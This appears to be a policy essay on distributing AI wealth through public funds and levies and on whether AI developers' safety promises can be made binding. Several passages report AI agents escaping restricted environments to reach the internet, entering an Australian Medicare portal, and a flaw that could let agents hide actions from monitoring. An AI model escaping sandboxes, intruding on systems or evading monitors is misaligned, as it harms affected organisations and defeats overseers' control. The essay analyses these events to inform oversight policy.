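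OpenAI proposes safety nets that automatically provide more cash, training and insurance against lower wages when disruption from AI passes a set threshold. This is one of the better ideas in the paper, because the unemployed would not have to win a political fight in the middle of a crisis. The United States already extends unemployment benefits in a similar way when a state's unemployment rate is high. But the design depends on choosing the right measure. A threshold based on the unemployment rate could miss people displaced by AI, because those who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed.

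OpenAI wants a "Right to AI", meaning affordable access for everyone, on a par with literacy or electricity. Altman went further in 2024, suggesting that everyone might receive a share of the computing power behind a future model, to use, sell or give away. Access could help citizens question officials and start businesses. But it would not replace wages, because it would be hard to earn a living from a service that everyone has.

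### A levy paid in shares

In "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman (2021) had already proposed paying for a fund with a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent on the market value of companies above a certain size, payable in shares, and on the value of privately held land, payable in cash. Adults would receive yearly distributions of shares and cash. He called this a new social contract, which would guarantee everyone a minimum without capping how rich anyone could become.

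Consider a single company worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation that OpenAI is reportedly seeking. The levy would collect shares worth $35 billion in the first year, or about $100 for each US resident. If the fund sold the shares and gave people the money, they would receive that $100 and own nothing. If it kept the shares, its stake after n years would be:

stake = 1 − (1 − 0.025)^n

The table assumes that the company's value never changes, that the United States has 340 million residents, and that the fund pays out 3 per cent of its holdings a year, roughly as Norway's does.

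| Years of the levy | Stake in the company | Value per resident | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | $200 | $6 |
| 10 | 22% | $920 | $28 |
| 20 | 40% | $1,640 | $49 |
| 28 | 51% | $2,090 | $63 |

The income is tiny, but after ten years the fund would own more than a fifth of the company, which would make it one of the biggest shareholders in most large companies. After 28 years it would own more than half. The public could take cash to help with next month's rent, or keep the shares and make sure they carried votes to gain a say in what the company does, but one levy can't do both well.

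A levy on one company, even one this valuable, could never support a population. Altman estimated that the same levy on all large companies and private land would pay each American adult about $13,500 a year, with more than a third coming from land. He assumed that company and land values would double in a decade and then fall by 15 per cent because of the tax. The payment would still be below the official poverty line for a person living alone, which is about $16,000. He expected AI to make goods much cheaper, so the money would buy more. If he was wrong about housing and medical care, many people without wages would still be poor.

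Altman saw several of the difficulties. Companies might stay private to avoid the tax, or pay money out to their shareholders instead of investing it. Voters might keep raising the rate, so he suggested a constitutional amendment to limit it. Under his plan, the fund would give the shares to citizens, so the public would own 22 per cent after ten years only if people kept them. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply because they needed money, and much of Russian industry soon belonged to a few rich men.

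### Stakes, gifts and pledges

The companies have since offered less. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in July on the talks about a government stake. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI would donate 1 to 5 per cent of its equity to start a public wealth fund, at no cost to taxpayers. Five per cent of $1.4 trillion is $70 billion, a one-time sum of about $200 per resident. Altman's own levy would collect the same amount in two years and then continue.

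Hill and Menke consider a version in which six large AI companies each give up 5 per cent of their shares, worth about $800 billion in total. They object that the fund would sell its shares and eventually run out, and they want a permanent one like Norway's. Their criticism is sound, but a permanent fund would make even smaller payments. If it held $800 billion and spent 3 per cent a year, each resident would receive about $70 a year.

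President Trump has been interested in public stakes in AI companies since at least June, when Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for them existed. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half. When TIME magazine asked Trump whether he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model is Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the shares and got no board seat.

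In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would receive 5 per cent of the company's shares if stockholders approve, and a further 2 per cent, at the board's discretion, for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might give to charities or make "direct distributions to specific populations". Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that the company has not disclosed the baseline or how it will calculate the steps. A tenfold rise in value could add 10 per cent of the shares if each step is measured from the one before, or 36 per cent if every step is half of the original baseline.

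Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit* reports that Anthropic expects about 20 per cent of its shares to go to the public good once its founders' and employees' pledges are included. This is much more than OpenAI is said to have offered, but Anthropic would own the fund and citizens would have no right to the money. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said it "remains to be seen" whether the structure will serve the public, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Elon Musk told Anthropic to give the shares directly to the public and promised every child in America one SpaceX share, worth about $146 at the price The National quotes.

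A written commitment made in advance could be more reliable than a gift. In "The Windfall Clause" (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies bind themselves to share extraordinary profits for the benefit of humanity. In their illustrative version, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in annual profits would owe about $171 billion, or $21 for each person on Earth.

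Companies might agree to this early because none knows which of them, if any, will become so rich, and the expected cost is low. The clause would also reach people outside the United States. Kenyan workers could lose their jobs to American AI just as American workers could, but an American wealth fund would pay the Kenyans nothing. However, companies have reason to regret such promises once they become expensive. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and said that the excess would benefit humanity, then gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

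### Objections to OpenAI's plan

Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, argues that the wealth fund would in effect put every citizen into an AI mutual fund and tie social programmes to the industry's success. Voters who depended on AI dividends might oppose safety rules that threatened those payments, much as a government that owns shares in a company has a reason to regulate it leniently. Norway's fund avoids some of this problem by investing abroad in thousands of companies. OpenAI's fund would also be diversified, which should help, but diversification would make it less useful if a handful of AI companies captured most of the gains, which is the outcome people most fear.

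He also thinks the public would pay for much of the plan. The Right to AI might mean public subsidies for a product that OpenAI sells, and the paper calls for government help in supplying power to data centres. Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, who comes from the opposite political direction, makes a similar complaint about subsidies. Both critics are probably right about this. A government could reduce the problem by giving people money or vouchers to spend with any supplier, including those who run open-weight models.

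Critics who spoke to Fortune were more divided about OpenAI's paper. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said that senators had heard the same ideas in 2023 and that nobody had built the means to carry them out. Lucia Velasco of the Inter-American Development Bank said OpenAI had the most at stake in the debate but thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called it "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", arguing that changes this large don't happen unless somebody fights for them.

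Leicht suggested that the industry put its lobbying money behind the proposals, which is a fair test of whether it means them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for policies friendly to AI companies. If the group began opposing candidates who voted against a wealth fund, OpenAI's support for one would be much easier to believe.

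### Would the payments last?

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* objects to the comparison with the 1930s. It describes the New Deal as a settlement that followed decades of industrial violence, not a plan that business leaders and officials designed together in a workshop. Employers and politicians had good reason to offer American workers terms because the workers could stop the factories, a threat that people whose work nobody needs could not make.

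Oil states offer some evidence on what citizens receive when the economy doesn't need their work. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from their resources, a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had one ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threats the rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power during a left-wing rebellion and had reason to win people over, whereas Equatorial Guinea's president faced no comparable threat.

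People can receive generous support from a state that doesn't need their work if it fears them. Drago and Laine doubt that such support would survive advanced AI, because a government that could detect every conspiracy and put down any revolt would have nothing to fear from its citizens and could withdraw what it had given. They would rather keep people economically valuable by building AI that helps them work instead of replacing them. That would preserve people's bargaining power for as long as it lasted, but employers will replace workers with AI if that costs less.

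Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution can itself weaken citizens. People have some economic leverage over a government that depends on taxes from their wages. If the government gets its money from AI instead and people live on its payments, it gains leverage over them. It could delay a payment to punish a protester, or raise payments to win an election. An unconditional universal payment would make this harder, because officials would have no lawful reason to treat people differently.

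Alaska shows how a payment can shrink even in a democracy. In 1976 its voters put a fund for oil money into the state constitution, and since 1982 the fund's earnings have paid every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could, because the constitution protected the fund's capital but not the payments. His successor won election promising to restore the full amount, but legislators have mostly declined to pay it, although the fund still has its capital.

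The schemes differ in the same way, by who could end them.

| Scheme | Source of the money | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Undecided | Congress |
| Automatic safety nets | Taxes | Congress |
| Altman's levy | Shares in large companies, and a land tax | Congress, unless an amendment guaranteed a minimum rate |
| A donated 5% stake | One gift from each company | The government, by selling the shares |
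| Anthropic's fund | The company's own shares | Anthropic |
| Windfall clause | Extraordinary profits | Nobody alone, if the contract is enforceable |

The terms will probably be easier to secure now than later. Workers can still strike, governments still rely largely on taxes on wages, and AI companies still need planning permission for their data centres. A constitutional amendment would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so it would be very hard to pass but just as hard to repeal. If citizens can get only one constitutional protection, Alaska's experience suggests that it should cover the payments as well as the shares. A body independent of the sitting government also needs to control the votes attached to the shares. Otherwise, a fund meant to give citizens power over AI companies would give it to the president.

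## Can developers' promises be made binding?

Promises to share the wealth from AI tend to shrink, as Thomas Hobbes might have expected. He wrote in *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", because when no power enforces an agreement, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards. AI developers face this problem when they promise to slow down or take more care. Governments could hold them to their promises, but in 2026 the US government mostly left them to police themselves.

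### Why two companies may both break a promise they want kept

Suppose two leading developers promise to delay their next models until they have better safeguards. The table uses invented figures to show what each would earn, in billions of dollars.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| **A breaks it** | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

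Company A earns $2 billion more by breaking its promise to slow down, whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. If each acts only in its own interest, both break the promise and earn $6 billion each, though both would prefer to keep it and earn $10 billion each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies can sincerely want a slowdown and still abandon it.

A $3 billion penalty for breaking the promise would change the result. A would earn $9 billion by breaking it instead of $10 billion by keeping it if B kept its promise, and $3 billion instead of $4 billion if B broke its promise. But the penalty has to be likely as well as large. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, a cheat loses only $1.5 billion on average, which is less than the $2 billion gained by cheating. Inspectors would have to catch more than two-thirds of breaches to make cheating unprofitable.

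Reliable verification can help even without a penalty, as long as each company can respond to what it learns. Suppose these earnings build up evenly over a year, and B keeps its promise until it finds out that A has broken it. If B finds out after a fraction *d* of the year, A earns 12*d* + 6(1 − *d*), or 6 + 6*d*, which is less than 10 if B finds out within eight months. However, A must expect B to keep the promise at first, since a company that expects its rival to cheat still does better by cheating too. The calculation also assumes that B can catch up as soon as it responds, which might not be true if A's AI had started to speed up its own development.

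Companies in other industries often make their promises binding by signing a contract that a court will enforce. This is difficult for AI developers because agreements between competitors to hold back their products are highly suspect under American antitrust law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

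The table leaves out the hopeful possibility that being careful might help a company compete. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that a responsible company can start a "race to the top" by attracting better staff and customers, which pushes its rivals to copy it. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. This may well work for practices that are easy to adopt. It is less likely to work for a long delay, which could make a company lose its place at the frontier.

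### Safety frameworks and training pauses

The best-known promise of this kind is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the table, Anthropic now promises to stop only when it would lose little by stopping.

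Anthropic decides for itself whether it has kept to the policy, though METR has reviewed several of its risk reports over the past year. The company was criticized for dropping the pledge but lost no money. OpenAI can change its own rules just as freely, and outsiders have no vote on the changes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its agents' attack in July. OpenAI says the new version will be stricter.

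The pauses of 2026 are better evidence in the companies' favour, because the table suggests that no developer should stop alone and two of them did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

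OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not have known that the pause had ended.

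During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

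OpenAI has made real sacrifices for safety. It says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever is monitored. It has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives as an example of a model the company withholds when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

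But the training pauses lasted only days or weeks, and each company chose when its pause began and ended. One simple explanation is that a developer that has just had an embarrassing accident gains more by fixing its security than it loses by pausing for two weeks. The pauses do not show that a developer would stop for six months while a rival continued. OpenAI's own committees review its decisions, overseen by a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI had resumed too early, it would not have broken any agreement or owed anyone money.

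OpenAI seems to see the need for something firmer. On 28 September, three days before the company ended the pause and resumed training, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally, the documentation would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework.

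### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei tries to address the lack of outside checks. He argues that developers must slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable swarm of agents behaving as OpenAI's did in July could cause catastrophic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet. He wants the extra time spent studying current models, which he thinks are now advanced enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

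Anthropic's CEO proposes three steps. First, each developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, while Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

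Anthropic has started to keep its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work inside the company. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without the company's approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says that Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information agreed in advance, and that METR may say publicly if it thinks too much has been removed.

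This is a considerable improvement on a company's word. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms, and METR's freedom to publish addresses part of his complaint, because METR can tell the public if Anthropic has broken a promise. His point about authority still stands, because METR can't make Anthropic keep its promises.

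Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the six researchers will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that people should treat their findings as the results of a pilot. Anthropic is also using SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, which makes Accenture an awkward choice, because the two companies formed a large partnership in 2025 to bring Claude to business customers.

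Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Those supervisors have legal powers, but even these are not always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had identified much of what was wrong but had not forced the bank to fix it quickly. METR may notice just as much, but it has no powers to use if Anthropic ignores it.

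### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks the company, and a committee of its board reviews the results.

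For two months the accord had few public deadlines. On 3 December administration officials met the signatories. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

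The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has acted. They are less help in judging the quality of its work, because each company chooses its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards. The accord has nothing comparable to the rules Congress passed after Enron collapsed in 2001. American companies already had auditors then, but Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors and required executives to certify their accounts, with prison as a possible punishment for lying.

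The accord itself sets no penalty for a signatory that ignores it. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, and investors can sue a listed company for misleading them, which will matter for Anthropic if it goes ahead with its planned share offering. So a developer takes a legal risk if it claims to have kept a promise that it has secretly broken, but much less risk if it openly changes the promise, as Anthropic did in February.

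The accord continues a long-standing practice of relying on voluntary commitments. The Biden administration obtained such commitments on testing from leading developers in 2023, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the voluntary framework in Trump's June 2026 order as a continuation of them. That framework asks developers to give the government access to advanced models before release.

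### What the law now requires

The European Union and several American states have gone further. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The table compares the Act with California's and New York's laws.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
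| Who must comply | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful, presumed to be those trained with over 10^25 operations | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with the main duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold |
| Main duties | For the most powerful models: test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
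| In force | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can officials withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents.

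California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once a company includes it in its framework. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its pledge to pause without breaking the law. The rule may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

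The state fines are also tiny for a large company. One with a turnover of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Europe's fines are more serious, because 3 per cent of that turnover is $1.2 billion.

Whether that would deter the company depends on what it could gain. Suppose it skips some required tests and releases a model three months early, which raises its sales over those months by 20 per cent, or $2 billion. If half of that goes on serving the extra customers, the company gains $1 billion, and the largest possible fine would outweigh this only if the company thought its chance of having to pay was above 83 per cent. If customers attracted by the early release stayed for a year, the gain would be about $4 billion, and the fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to pay.

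The Commission's power to have a model taken off the European market is probably the better deterrent, because it removes the gain itself. If Europe supplied a fifth of the same company's sales, losing that market for a year would cost it $8 billion in revenue. A regulator might hesitate to use this power against a product that millions of people rely on, and companies know this. The power would be easier to use in the first weeks after a release.

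Both approaches have a gap where the danger has lately been greatest. The AI Act largely leaves out research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. California does better by requiring large developers to report regularly to the state on the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but it relies on the developers' own summaries.

### The Medicare portal

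An OpenAI agent also gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was late to tell the Australian government. Australians cannot vote for the American officials who oversee OpenAI.

Australian privacy law requires an organisation that holds personal information to report a serious breach, but it does not put the same duty on an outsider whose software broke in. The law therefore depends on the organisation noticing the breach, when the developer may be the only one who knows about it. American rules would not reliably fill this gap. California's incident reports go to its own Office of Emergency Services, and the law's definition of a critical incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. If an AI agent entered a foreign government's website and hurt nobody, the incident might not qualify.

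A late warning adds to the harm of an intrusion, because until the government knows about it, it can't check what the agent saw, close the way in or tell the people affected. But the developer has a reason to wait, since every disclosure brings bad publicity. OpenAI could say in its defence that a company needs time to establish what happened. It has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing their behaviour after July, and hasty messages might have been wrong.

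The usual answer to that difficulty is to require the warning first and the explanation later. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to tell the regulator about most breaches and lets them supply the details afterwards. Under a similar rule, developers who found that their agents had entered a government's systems would have a few days to tell that government. Australia could impose this rule on companies that sell AI there, and would have some leverage over OpenAI, though less than the EU has. A small country whose market matters little to a developer would still depend on the developer's goodwill, unless the developer's home government enforced the rule on every country's behalf.

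### Amodei's case for legislation, and the lobbying against it

In June, three months before he called for a slowdown, Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. He had supported them in 2025 because nobody could yet tell what form the dangers would take, and a more detailed law might have created paperwork while missing the real risks. He thinks the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Mythos Preview has ended that uncertainty. His model for regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines may fly them.

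According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wants qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An agency could then block a release or withdraw a model already on sale. This would add the enforcement that Anthropic's own policy lacks and apply it to rivals too. It also makes sense of the company's apparent change of mind because, as the payoff table shows, a developer that won't pause alone can consistently ask for a law that makes everybody pause.

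The June plan focused on release, so it would have done little about accidents during training. Amodei's November essay partly addresses this. It lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole. He still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

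Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei regards the five as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override the states. But Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, which encourages others to join both races. He thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law that brought every company up to Anthropic's standard would still leave most of the danger in place.

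Much of the industry has worked to keep the law weak. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. New York's legislature voted for RAISE Act fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump's order of June 2026 asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant's account that Trump delayed signing the stricter draft after objections from the industry, including from the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

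Anthropic also lobbies, but on the other side. In February it gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation, and it promised substantial money for its June proposals. Critics asked for this kind of backing for OpenAI's wealth fund, and Anthropic does better on that test than most companies. Its spending doesn't show whether the rules it wants are good.

### Capture, delay and competition

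Rules that the largest companies help to write may end up protecting them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to an August meeting about regulating frontier models, while smaller developers complained that they could not see the rules. California and New York try to spare small firms with a $500 million revenue threshold, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions free them from the burden. The start-ups may be right if large customers ask every supplier for the same paperwork.

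Capture can also make a regulator too lenient with the companies it oversees. The FAA, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would depend even more on the developers' knowledge. That is a good reason to pay for independent experts and publish the rules, but not to do without an agency, since companies have even more influence when they police themselves.

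Amodei himself complains that law is too slow. He compares Congress to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, and thinks even the policies of 2026 are at least a year behind the technology. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should therefore set voluntary standards alongside legislation. That is sensible as long as the standards prepare the way for a law, but they could also give Congress an excuse not to pass one, as the accord does.

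Legislators can reduce the problem by setting the duties in law and letting officials update the technical details. The European Commission can already change the amount of computation at which a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and California has told one of its departments to review the definitions in its law every year. Neither arrangement would be quick enough if models' abilities advanced sharply within a few months. An agency with emergency powers might be, but its powers would need the same limits as any other emergency powers.

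President Trump objects that a country that restrains its developers will lose to one that does not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the same proposal an attempt to hold China back, which is some evidence that a slowdown would not simply hand China the lead. Amodei also wants to keep tight export controls on advanced chips so that China could not use the slowdown to overtake.

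The strength of this objection depends on the kind of rule. A 30-day review before each release delays every model by a month, but the delays don't accumulate, because the developer can train the next model while it waits. A limit on the pace of development, however, causes a delay that keeps growing. If American developers were four months ahead and a law cut their pace by a quarter while their rivals continued as before, the lead would be gone in 16 months. The first three of Amodei's five principles could therefore work in one country alone. The last two would need either an agreement with China or chip controls that slowed Chinese developers just as much.
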